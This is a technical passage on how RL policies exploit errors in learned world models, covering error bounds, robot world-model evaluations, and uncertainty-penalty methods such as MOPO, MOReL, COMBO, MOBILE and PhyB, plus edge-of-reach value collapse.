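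$$H(\varepsilon,d)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/d}}{2}$$

and a rougher version, √(ε/*d*), is easier to remember. A more forgiving tolerance helps, though not dramatically. With ε = 10, a tenth of the largest possible return at γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows about 37 steps, and 100 steps need an error of about 0.001.

The horizon here is the effective horizon, not the length of a rollout. Short rollouts do not shorten the chain of predictions behind a value estimate, because Bellman updates link one imagined transition to the next. Lowering γ shortens the chain, but it also makes the policy neglect distant rewards. Nan Jiang and others argued in 2015 that a shorter effective horizon is better when data are scarce, and the safe horizon supports the same conclusion.

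The formula is exact in the sense that, for any horizon beyond *H*, some environment and some model with error *d* are ε-exploitable. The construction again has one state that gives reward and one that gives none. In the environment, the first action is safe and the second leads to the state without reward with probability *d*. The two actions are swapped in the model, so the worse action has the higher value there.

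Ordinary models do much less harm than the guarantee allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes four small models of a three-state environment with γ = 0.9, where returns cannot exceed 10. Two of them came from a computer search through random transition tables, and both reverse some pairs. Their errors are 0.81 and 0.64, for which the guarantee allows reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest actual reversals are 0.66 and 4.35. A third model mixes the true probabilities with 30% pure chance. Its error is 0.14 and the guarantee allows reversals of up to 5.6, yet it reverses nothing, because it blurs the effects of all actions alike and so the better action stays better.

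### Why the bounds fit robots badly

Three assumptions stand between these results and the methods that train on D4RL.

The first is that *d* is a maximum over all states and actions. An offline algorithm can't measure it, because a model with a tiny error on held-out transitions may still be entirely wrong about one unrecorded action, which makes *d* equal to 1. The maximum can also overstate the harm, because it includes errors at states the policy never reaches. Applying the first equation of the proof repeatedly shows that the gap is a discounted sum of the harm done at each state the policy visits in the model. A wrong prediction adds to this sum only if the policy encounters it in the model and the predicted state has a different value from the real one.

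The finite number of states is the second assumption. The exploitation theorem relies on it, and the paper leaves continuous states to later work.

Total variation causes the most trouble in practice because it measures whether two predictions differ but not how far apart they are. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an environment that randomly adds or subtracts a constant *c*₁ from the state and a model that uses *c*₂ instead. From a given starting point, the total variation distance is 1 whenever the constants differ, whether they are 1.00 and 1.01 or 1 and 50. Most offline methods use Gaussian models, which give any single point a probability of zero, while the MuJoCo simulator produces exactly one next state. The distance is therefore 1 at every state and action, however good the model is, and the tight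 bound at γ = 0.99 is 99.

The Wasserstein distance behaves better. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, and in the example it equals |*c*₁ − *c*₂|. Using it requires a further quantity, the Lipschitz constant *K*, which is the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If the model's one-step Wasserstein error is never more than *e*, then its error after *n* steps of a fixed action sequence is at most

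$$e\left(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}\right)$$

because each step stretches the error so far by at most *K* and adds at most *e* of its own. With *e* = 0.01, the limit never exceeds 0.1 if *K* is 0.9. It reaches 1 after 100 steps if *K* is 1, and about 26 if *K* is 1.05.

If the reward is smooth too, changing by at most *L* per unit of distance, the gap in value is at most γ*Le* / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*K*)). Asadi and colleagues state this for *K* below one half, but the sum in their proof converges whenever γ*K* is below 1. At γ = 0.99, even this weaker condition excludes the many systems that can stretch distances by much more than 1% in a step. In their example grid world, *K* is 2 because an obstacle can block one of two neighbouring agents while the other moves on. The same problem arises when a robot's foot can either just touch the ground or just miss it. The bound may use the constant of either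 the model or the environment, whichever is smaller, so a smooth model can lower *K*. But if the environment has sudden jumps, a smooth model must be wrong near them, which raises *e*.

The derivation for a fixed action sequence also does not account for a policy that may choose a different action when it receives a slightly wrong state, which adds to the divergence. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers this case for deterministic transitions. Its bound has the same form but is multiplied by a term that grows with how sharply the policy's actions change with the state.

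### How fast errors grow in measurements

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured the compounding error that the theory only bounds. They trained networks to predict one step ahead, fed each prediction back in as the next input, and compared the resulting trajectories with the true ones.

Their cleanest test used an artificial linear system with three state variables, in which a single number, ρ, sets the stability. The results followed the pattern that the Lipschitz bound predicts. When ρ was well below 1, disturbances died out and the prediction error soon levelled off. The error grew much faster as ρ approached 1, and above 1 it grew too quickly to plot.

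Other factors mattered less than one might expect. More noise in the system made predictions worse from the start but did not make the error grow faster. Raising the number of state variables from 3 to 81 did not make it grow faster either, as long as the system stayed equally stable. The type of network had some effect, but the best type for one task was often not the best for another. Errors also grew with the number of steps on data from real robots, a 27-gram quadrotor and a walking quadruped.

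Lambert and colleagues report that, in most cases, prediction error stops growing only after the predictions have become useless for control. Prediction error is also a crude guide to a model's usefulness. A model that always predicts a state of zero was a strong competitor on long-horizon error, though it could not be used to control a robot.

*AnyGoal*, a 2026 benchmark, comes closer to the offline problem because it tests what happens when a new policy combines states and actions differently from the recorded one. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on goal-directed recordings, changed the goal, and measured errors over 5 and 25 steps. In one pair of tasks, the recordings show an agent pushing a T-shaped block into place, and the new goal is to steer around the block. Each position and each action occurs in the recordings, but many of the combinations are rare or absent.

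To rule out faulty vision as the cause, Nam and colleagues gave some models the true state instead of camera images. The prediction error of these models often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand when the new goal required handling objects. It rose far less, and sometimes fell, when the agent only had to move through free space. Inaccurate predictions also did less harm to planning in free space, since many routes lead to the goal and the planner needs only one. Manipulating an object leaves fewer routes, and in those tasks prediction error and success rate were more closely related.

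The recorded data is part of the explanation. If the behaviour policy nearly always takes the same action in some region, a network can predict the next state well there while making little use of the action. Nam and colleagues changed the action while holding the state fixed, and found that predictions changed least where the recorded behaviour was most uniform. This low sensitivity is a concern for offline training, which relies on the model to distinguish between actions, though it does not prove that a prediction is wrong.

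### Predicted and real success of robot policies

When exploitation is defined by reversed rankings, the most relevant measurements come from video world models, networks that predict the camera images that follow a robot's actions. Researchers use them to estimate how often a policy would succeed at a task, and can then compare the estimate with real trials or a physics simulator.

In most of these comparisons, the models are too optimistic. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of one policy in world models and in a simulator, from the same starting positions. Two models without the paper's correction predicted too many successes, especially for the weakest versions, which made the gap between good and bad policies look smaller. The paper also shows why ordinary training does not fix this. With further training to predict pixels, the pixel error kept falling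 slowly, but the model's ability to score successful action sequences above failed ones soon stopped improving. The few pixels where a gripper meets an object contribute little to the average error, though the contact there often determines whether the grasp holds.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful action sequences, executed them to see which ones now failed, and obtained the model's estimates for them. On one set of simulated tasks, a released model gave 79% of 484 failing sequences a value above 0.5, and ranked successes above failures no more often than chance. On a physical arm, a video model fine-tuned on successful demonstrations predicted a success-like outcome for 27 of 30 failed attempts. On another set of simulated tasks, the released model gave only 2.5% of failures a value above 0.5, but it also scored 99.7% of the successful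 sequences as failures. A model can therefore be pessimistic on average and still be no use for choosing between actions.

Other results are much better. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluated six policies in 90 sessions each, and its world model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. It also measured ranking reversals, weighting each by the real difference between the two policies, much as the tolerance ε does. The result was 0.002, so any reversals involved policies of almost equal quality. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 with 20 real trials per policy. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model tended to show failed grasps as completed, and its predicted success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average. The improved model's were off by 7.1 points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) improved the ranking of policies,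 but tasks remained easier in its model than in reality. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) likewise concludes that predicted rates do not always match the real ones but help in ranking policies.

These correlations are weaker evidence about offline training than they look. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *DreamTrue*, the world model received each policy's action sequence and predicted what would follow. The policies never had to react to wrong images, so errors could not build up that way. The policies also had not been trained to score well in the model. The bounds cover every possible policy because an optimiser may search for the one the model overrates most, and testing a handful of policies that were not trained in the model does not show how much it would overrate that one.

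Liu and colleagues come closer to it, because they also trained policies inside their world models and then ran them on a real robot, with 50 trials on each of four tasks. Training in the uncorrected, over-optimistic model raised the average success rate by 8 percentage points over the starting policy, and training in the corrected model raised it by 20. With so few trials, the 8-point gain could be chance, but there is no sign of the collapse that the worst case allows. The policy probably avoided the model's worst errors because the tasks were short, the reward was success or failure, and training began from a policy that had already learned from demonstrations.

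## Does it help to penalise transitions the model is unsure of?

Several offline methods leave the model unchanged but lower the reward or value of transitions it is unsure of, a strategy known as pessimism. If we knew how much error each wrong prediction added to a policy's return in the model, we could subtract it from the reward at every step, and that return would equal the policy's real return. This error is unknown offline, so the methods use an estimate of how wrong the model may be.

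### Subtracting the possible error

MOPO lowers the reward. Let *G*(*s*, *a*) be the amount by which the model overrates the outcome of an action, that is, the average real value of the next states it predicts minus the average real value of the next states that actually follow. Yu and colleagues start from an exact identity, in which the policy runs in the learned model *T̂*:

$$J_T(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\,G(s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

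In the example of *s*₁ and *s*₂, the model predicts a next state worth 10, but the real next state is worth 4, so γ*G* is 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 5.4. Subtracting 5.4 from the model's predicted return of 9 gives the real return, 3.6.

*G* depends on real values, which an offline algorithm can't measure. MOPO's theory therefore replaces γ*G* with an upper limit λ*u*(*s*, *a*). Here *u* is an estimate of the distance between the predicted and the real next states that must never be too low, and λ converts distance into value. With rewards between 0 and 1 and total variation as the distance, λ is γ/(1 − γ), or 99 at γ = 0.99. The policy then trains on the penalised reward

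$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The penalised return in the model can never exceed the real return, and this leads to a guarantee. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return. Its real return is at least its penalised return, which is at least that of any other policy π. The penalised return of π is in turn at most 2λε(π) below its real return, where ε(π) is the discounted sum of *u* along the path that π takes in the model. One λε(π) is the penalty itself, and the other allows for the model having underrated π. Hence, for every π,

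$$J_T(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_T(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)$$

If π is the behaviour policy, ε(π) should be small, because the model was trained on that policy's data. MOPO should then perform at least about as well as the behaviour policy.

All of this requires an error estimate that is never too low, and no such estimate exists for a neural network. Yu and colleagues instead use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output, and choose λ by trial. This penalty can stay small when two networks confidently predict different states. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically coming from ensemble disagreement, which is true of many methods derived from MOPO but not of MOPO itself.

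Yu and colleagues also tried disagreement as the penalty and compared both versions with no penalty. On halfcheetah medium-replay, MOPO's penalty made almost no difference to the average return, which was 6,406 with it and 6,409 without. The penalty mattered much more when they kept the recorded data but changed the task. In one test, the data came from a halfcheetah learning to run, and the new reward was for jumping. MOPO's return was 4,017, against 3,577 with the disagreement penalty and −981 without any. The runs without a penalty had a standard deviation of 5,625, so some of them may have done well, but the results were unreliable.

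### Ending the episode instead

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. In the theory, a pair is known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be below a limit. The practical version uses four trained networks and counts a pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two of their predicted next states exceeds a threshold. In the model, unknown pairs lead to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

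Both methods can correct the choice between *a* and *b* in the earlier example. Suppose the uncertainty estimate for *b* is zero. With MOPO, *a* is worth 9 − λ*u* and *b* is worth 5.4, so the policy switches to *b* once the penalty on *a* exceeds 3.6. The model overrates *a* by 5.4, so the penalty can be almost a third too small and still prevent the mistake. Only the difference between the penalties on *a* and *b* affects the choice. With MOReL, a flagged *a* leads to HALT. At κ = 1, HALT is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 and *a* is worth −9, so the policy takes *b*. If the disagreement is just under the threshold, *a* keeps its full value of 9 and the policy still takes it.

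Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the softer penalty because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. But there is clearer evidence that MOReL's hard stop (HALT) prevents model exploitation. When Kidambi and colleagues trained without HALT, the policy at first did about as well as earlier offline methods, but its real return on hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d fell after a few hundred updates. With HALT, the real return rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model never went far above it.

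A later variant, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also cuts off flagged transitions, but gives zero reward in the final state instead of a negative one. Stopping therefore acts as a penalty only where continuing would have a positive value.

### Networks that are wrong together

Both penalties depend on the ensemble signalling uncertainty. To show when it does, we can use an example where the state is a single number, with *s*₁ at 0 and *s*₂ at 1, and each network confidently predicts a standard deviation of 0.05. The table adds a third measure, the ensemble standard deviation, which combines the noise the networks predict with the spread of their predicted means.

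| What the networks predict | MOPO's measure | MOReL's measure | Ensemble standard deviation | Is the model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half predict 0, half predict 1, and the truth is 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | Half the networks are |
| All predict 0, and the truth is 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | Yes, by 1 |
| All predict 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the outcome really is that random | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | No |

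In the second row, the policy enters *s*₂ without any warning, whichever measure the algorithm uses. This is realistic because the networks have the same design and train on the same transitions. In MOReL, they differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Where the data fit one simple pattern, all the networks are likely to learn it, so they can agree even where data are missing. In Borderworld, every network could predict the same impossible position inside the border. A disaster that occurs once in 5,000 tries and is missing from the dataset would be missing from all the predictions.

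Kim and Oh (2023), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-Based Conservatism*, estimate how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and penalise the rare ones, instead of relying on disagreement. This penalty would apply at the border, and at *s*₂ if its action were rare. It wouldn't apply to the missing disaster, which follows an action that is common in the data.

### How well uncertainty tracks error

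Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six uncertainty measures with the model's true errors. They first trained models on one D4RL dataset and tested them on other datasets from the same robot. For a harder test based on model exploitation, they trained policies in the model without any penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then loaded each state and action from those policies' rollouts into the simulator and recorded what happened next.

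The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true error. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranks transitions in exactly the order of their error.

| Measure | Halfcheetah, other datasets | Halfcheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL's | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
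| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These correlations are fairly strong, and the three measures differ less than one would expect from their formulas. Two other measures, which compare the probabilities that the networks assign to a next state, were nearly useless on halfcheetah. The drop from about 0.8 to about 0.6 on halfcheetah is worrying because it occurs on the transitions that a policy makes when it exploits the model. Even 0.6 probably overstates how well the penalties work, because the policies in this test trained without one, and training against a penalty favours exactly those errors that the penalty misses.

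Lu and colleagues also found that errors come in spikes along a rollout, after which the model can return to valid predictions, rather than simply building up. The three measures detected the worst 1% of errors far better than chance, but their average precision was only 0.20 to 0.26, so roughly three or four of every five alarms would be false. The measures were better at detecting wrong predictions than distance from the dataset, so a policy may go far from the data without a penalty if the networks agree. Lu and colleagues see this as a possible strength, because the model may well be right there.

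The evidence is less favourable on tasks that require new behaviour. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) plotted MOPO's uncertainty measure against true model error on the jumping halfcheetah and on an ant that had to run at an angle, and the measure predicted the error poorly. The paper tested one measure on two tasks and gave no correlation coefficient. But MOPO's penalty had made its largest difference on these same two tasks, which suggests that even a crude penalty can keep a policy out of the regions where the model is worst.

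### Lowering values without an uncertainty estimate

COMBO gives up on measuring uncertainty. It trains the critic on recorded and imagined transitions as usual, but adds a term to the training loss that lowers the critic's values on state-action pairs from rollouts and raises them on pairs from the dataset:

$$\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

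For a critic that stores a separate value for every pair, the effect has an exact form. If a pair makes up a share ρ of the rollouts and a share *d* of the dataset, and a fraction *f* of each training batch is real, each update lowers the target by

$$\beta\,\frac{\rho-d}{f\,d+(1-f)\,\rho}$$

With *f* = 0.5, a pair that makes up 2% of the rollouts and 0.1% of the data loses about 1.8β. A pair that is equally common in both loses nothing, and one that is more common in the data gains. The reduction can't exceed 2β, however wrong the model is.

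If the recorded policy seldom took *a* in *s*, COMBO lowers the value of *a* even when all the networks wrongly predict *s*₁. In the case just described, with β = 2, the reduction is 3.6, barely enough to make the policy prefer *b*. The reduction would be the same if the model were right. Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough β the average estimated value at the starting states does not exceed the real one, and the proof needs no uncertainty estimate. They also chose β without test episodes, by taking the setting with the lowest value of the added term. Few of the competing methods can be tuned without test episodes.

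COMBO uses CQL's penalty, which CQL applies only at recorded states. COMBO did well on tasks that demand new behaviour. Its average return on the jumping halfcheetah was 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO, 3,229 for MOReL and 741 for CQL. When a simulated robot arm had to close a door using data from policies trained to open it, COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, MOPO 66% and MOReL 43%.

### Disagreement about value

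A small error in a predicted state can sharply reduce the return, even though some large errors don't affect it. In *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore argue that uncertainty about the next state is only a rough proxy for error in the critic's training target, which is what matters. Their method, MOBILE, measures how much the Bellman targets differ across the ensemble. It computes a target from each of several predicted next states, usually ten, and subtracts a multiple of the targets' spread.

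Suppose half the networks predict *s*₁ and half *s*₂, and the critic correctly values *s*₂ at 4. The targets are 9 and 3.6, with an average of 6.3 and a standard deviation of 2.7. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 3.6, so the policy takes *b*. If *s*₂ were also worth 10, the targets would agree and *a* would rightly receive no penalty, though MOReL might still flag it.

The weakness is that the penalty now depends on the critic. If the critic has never trained at *s*₂ and its value estimate there is 12, the targets are 9 and 10.8, the penalty shrinks to 0.9, and *a* looks as good as before. Rollouts that continue past *s*₂ would correct the estimate by training the critic there, but rollouts that end at *s*₂ would not.

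Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such penalties meet the condition of a general theorem on pessimism, which requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error in the Bellman target, with high probability, for every state and action. They counted how often the penalty was large enough for transitions from ten evaluation episodes per policy. Averaged over twelve D4RL datasets, this held 6% of the time for MOPO, 33% for MOBILE and 41% for their own method, MOMBO. MOMBO passes the mean and variance of the prediction through the critic layer by layer instead of drawing random next states, which removes sampling noise.

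Yet these policies work. On hopper medium-replay, MOBILE scored 105.1 even though its penalty covered the error only 3% of the time. The guarantee can't explain that score. A likelier explanation is that, as in the example, a penalty that is too small still works if it is larger for the bad action than for the good one.

### Scores from 2020 to 2024

The table gives average normalised scores over the same twelve locomotion tasks.

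| Method | Average | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MBPO, no penalty | 23.5 | Yu and colleagues, 2020 |
| MOPO | 36.7 | Yu and colleagues, 2020 |
| MOReL | 64.4 | Kidambi and colleagues, 2020 |
| COMBO | 66.8 | Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021 |
| MOPO's method, settings retuned | 65.2 | Lu and colleagues, 2021 |
| MOPO, from the logs of a later code library | 67.6 | Akgül and colleagues, 2024 |
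| MOBILE | 79.8 | Akgül and colleagues, 2024 |
| MOMBO | 79.5 | Akgül and colleagues, 2024 |

Penalising uncertain transitions improved on the unpenalised model in eleven of the twelve cases that Yu and colleagues tested. The exception was hopper medium-expert, where MOPO, which uses the penalty, scored 23.7 and plain MBPO scored 56.0, though MBPO's scores varied widely between runs.

Much of MOPO's later improvement, which brought it level with MOReL and COMBO, came from tuning. Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the uncertainty measure, the penalty's weight, the number of networks and the length of the rollouts. For several tasks it chose rollouts of more than 40 steps and weights of almost 40, whereas Yu and colleagues had mostly set both to 1 or 5. On hopper medium, the score rose from 17.3 to 69.3. Lu and colleagues say longer rollouts help because they give the policy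 more data on its own behaviour, while a strong enough penalty limits the extra errors. With a single setting for all tasks, which is a more realistic test, the average score was 49.0. Newer versions of the datasets also explain some of the differences, since MOReL's figure comes from a revised release with better recorded data.

More than half of MOBILE's lead over the library's MOPO comes from hopper medium and hopper medium-expert, where MOPO's scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 38 and 44. On the other ten datasets, the average lead is about 6 points. Part of MOBILE's advantage is therefore that its training fails less often.

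Akgül and colleagues also compared the three methods using the same penalty weight for all of them, on datasets that mix 1% good data with recordings of a random policy. MOMBO averaged 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9, all much lower than on the standard datasets. MOPO again came last, but it trailed MOBILE by only 4.5 points instead of 12. MOMBO, which had been level with MOBILE, led it by 4.6.

### Beliefs over many models

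The ensemble can also serve as a set of competing hypotheses about the environment. Bayesian methods assign each model a probability and plan using all of them. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (Jeong et al., 2023) uses a cautious lower bound on the resulting value estimate and reports average gains of 23% over MOReL and 24% over COMBO.

The most recent method of this kind is PhyB, from *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026). PhyB trains a large pool of models and repeatedly draws ten from it. For each state and action, it computes the critic's expected value *q* under each of the ten and keeps the five lowest. The Bellman target uses an average of these five, weighted in proportion to exp(−*q*/0.33), so lower values get more weight. PhyB also limits how far each update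 can move the policy. Lin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is among the ten models, the resulting value estimate exceeds the real return by at most a small term that depends on the weighting.

Suppose nine of ten networks predict *s*₁, one predicts *s*₂, and the critic is correct about both. MOBILE's average target is 8.46 with a standard deviation of 1.62, so after subtracting one standard deviation *a* is worth 6.84 and still beats *b*. In PhyB, *s*₂ is among the lowest five, and because its value is lower by 6, its weight is about 80 million times that of any other. The target becomes 3.6, and the policy takes *b*. One network's different prediction is enough to prevent the mistake, but it would affect the target just as much if it were wrong. If all ten networks predict *s*₁, PhyB detects the error no better than earlier methods.

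Lin and colleagues report that PhyB averages 91.0 over 18 D4RL datasets, with the same settings throughout. MOReL averages 65.1, and EPQ, the best model-free method, averages 85.4. PMDB, a 2022 method that also plans against the more pessimistic of several sampled models, averages 88.2. Most of the competitors' scores come from earlier publications, and the comparison leaves out MOBILE. On the twelve datasets for which Akgül and colleagues report MOBILE's scores, PhyB averages 81.7 and MOBILE 79.8. With different code and four runs each, that is close to a tie, so three years of refinement have added little on this benchmark. The stronger claim for PhyB is that it needs no tuning for each dataset.

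In its other test, an agent must sell a currency within a fixed time while the exchange rate fluctuates at random, and the recorded data come from a random policy. PhyB scored 101.6, MOPO 64.7 and COMBO 55.0. MOPO's penalty may work badly here because it includes the predicted noise, and the exchange rate is noisy however much data one has. But TD3+BC, which has no model, did nearly as well as PhyB with 100.4, and RAMBO, which trains its model to be pessimistic, scored 99.6.

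Recent papers differ on whether to trust uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a MOPO-style penalty with a different policy-training algorithm to train policies for real robots. In *VIPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) regard such heuristic estimates as potentially unreliable and use the critic's estimates to improve the model's training.

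### What caution costs

A penalty on *a* helps only if the model is likely enough to be wrong. If the model is right, *a* returns 9 and *b* returns 5.4, so choosing *b* loses 3.6. If the model is wrong and the critic is accurate at *s*₂, choosing *b* gains 1.8, so *b* is the better choice only if the chance of an error exceeds two thirds. If the critic was never trained at *s*₂ and the policy would pick the worthless action there, choosing *b* gains 5.4, and the threshold drops to 40%. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on the return the policy would get after a model error, which none of these penalties measures directly.

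Kidambi and colleagues bound how much return MOReL can lose by penalising uncertain transitions. Let *T* be the step at which the best policy first takes an action that the detector flags. With perfect planning, plenty of data, and rewards between −1 and 1, the learned policy can fall short of the best one by at most the average of 2γ<sup>*T*</sup>/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, where no gap can exceed 200, this is 181 if *T* is 10, 73 if *T* is 100, and 10 if *T* is 300. Losing good actions that the data barely cover can therefore reduce return much more early in an episode than late. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in some environments any algorithm that learns only from the dataset must lose nearly as much, because it can't tell the good unrecorded action from a bad one.

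That worst case assumes that the data contain nothing about the missing actions. A learned model often generalises to them, and pessimism can then discard knowledge that the policy could have used. The most direct evidence comes from PhyB, which adjusts its pessimism through the number of models drawn and the number kept. On the three medium-expert datasets, Lin and colleagues got their best results by drawing five models and keeping all five, the least pessimistic setting they report. On halfcheetah, this scored 113.9, while drawing ten and keeping only the lowest four scored 95.5. Both settings still gave more weight to the more pessimistic models, so the experiment does not show that pessimism is unnecessary. However, other recent Bayesian methods, such as NEUBAY, do train without it.

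Penalising uncertain transitions also does not prevent one kind of failure. Training with short rollouts can collapse even when the model is perfect. In that case, the model's networks all make the same predictions, so the penalty is zero.

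## Are wrong transitions the real cause of the failures?

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model in offline model-based training with the simulator itself and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. On most hopper and walker2d datasets, the resulting policies scored little better than random ones. Papers usually describe this kind of training as ordinary online training in an imperfect copy of the environment, but if that description were complete, a perfect copy would have removed the problem.

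They blame the short rollouts, which leave the critic relying on states where it has never trained.

### States that only the last step reaches

Suppose rollouts last *k* steps and start from states in the offline dataset. A state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it in exactly *k* steps and no policy can reach it sooner. With a Gaussian model, every state has some chance of being reached sooner, so the second condition becomes that this chance is below a small threshold.

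Suppose *k* = 2 and a rollout goes from a recorded state A to B and then to D. The algorithm stores the transitions A to B and B to D. The Bellman update for the second transition uses the critic's estimate at D to update its estimate at B. If D is edge-of-reach, no stored transition starts there, so the critic never trains at D and its estimate there remains a guess. A rollout can also end in a state C that is one step away from another recorded state. Other rollouts can pass through C and continue, so the critic can train there, and errors in its estimate at C do no lasting harm.

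An error of ε at the last state adds γ<sup>*k*−*t*</sup>ε to the estimate for step *t* of the rollout. With γ = 0.99 and *k* = 5, about 95% of the error reaches the estimate for the first step. As with unfamiliar actions, training steers the policy towards estimates that are too high. Every rollout stops on reaching D, so no experience of acting there corrects the estimates at D. Because the network also shares parameters across states, raising the estimate at B tends to raise the one at D, which raises the next target for B, and the estimates can grow without limit.

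This can all happen without a wrong transition, since D may be a real state that the model predicted correctly. A faulty model can create more states like D by ending rollouts in impossible states.

### Replacing the model with the simulator

The test used MOBILE, which penalises disagreement about value, on nine locomotion datasets with six runs each. Every uncertainty penalty is zero under the true dynamics, so Sims and colleagues infer that the result also holds for MOPO, MOReL and all similar methods.

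| Dataset | Learned model, with MOBILE's penalty | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Halfcheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| Halfcheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |
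| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 |

The failures were milder on halfcheetah, and the paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that hopper and walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, while halfcheetah episodes always run their full length. A hopper policy trained on distorted value estimates may fall at once and score almost nothing, whereas a halfcheetah policy with the same problem can keep moving.

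In a second experiment, on walker2d medium-expert, the researchers blended the learned model's next states and rewards with the simulator's in varying proportions. MOPO's score collapsed as the blend approached the simulator, even though they retuned the penalty's weight over a range from 1 to 200. Retuning did not help because the penalty itself was shrinking to zero.

Both experiments change model accuracy and the penalty together, because a more accurate model also has a smaller penalty. They show that the penalty had some benefit unrelated to model error, which was lost when the penalty vanished, but not that accuracy itself does harm. They also leave open how much of the failure in a *learned* model without a penalty comes from its wrong transitions.

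The paper argues that errors in the learned model's rewards are too small to explain the inflated value estimates. When an agent was trained without a penalty in the learned model for walker2d medium-expert, the critic's estimates passed 10<sup>10</sup>. At γ = 0.99, a value that large would require a reward of about 10<sup>8</sup> per step. The agent earned 3.96 per step in the model, and the true reward was also 3.96. The model and true rewards were 4.89 and 5.01 on halfcheetah medium, and 2.37 and 2.44 on hopper medium-replay.

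This is a strong argument. If rewards stay below 10, correct values can't exceed 1,000 even in a model that gets every next state wrong, because the effective horizon is only 100 steps. The explosion must come from the way the critic computes values. But the comparison of rewards doesn't rule out that wrong transitions helped to start it, for instance by sending rollouts into impossible states where the critic had to extrapolate.

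### Correcting 0.4% of the states

To isolate the cause, Sims and colleagues built a small environment in which the state is a point on a plane and each action is added to the position. They trained with the true dynamics. Rollouts started from a square around the origin and lasted 10 steps, compared with 30 for a full episode, so the edge-of-reach states formed a band around the region that nine steps can cover.

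Performance rose for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to steer toward states and actions outside its training data, and by round 160 it was reaching the band. After that, the value estimates diverged and performance collapsed. The final policy went to an arbitrary spot in the band regardless of the reward.

The researchers then repeated the training but gave the critic the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training. The collapse disappeared, and the policy learned the task.

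This is some of the strongest causal evidence in the field, because the intervention changed only one thing and the model had no errors. However, the environment, like Borderworld, was designed to trigger the mechanism. Nobody has published the same correction on the simulated robots. It would be possible there, since the simulator can compute a policy's real return from any state, but it would take a lot of computation.

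### Taking the lowest of ten critics

Their remedy is Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL). It drops the penalty on the model's uncertainty and trains *N* critics instead of the usual two, with a target that uses the lowest of their estimates:

$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q^i(s',\pi(s')),\qquad n=1,\dots,N$$

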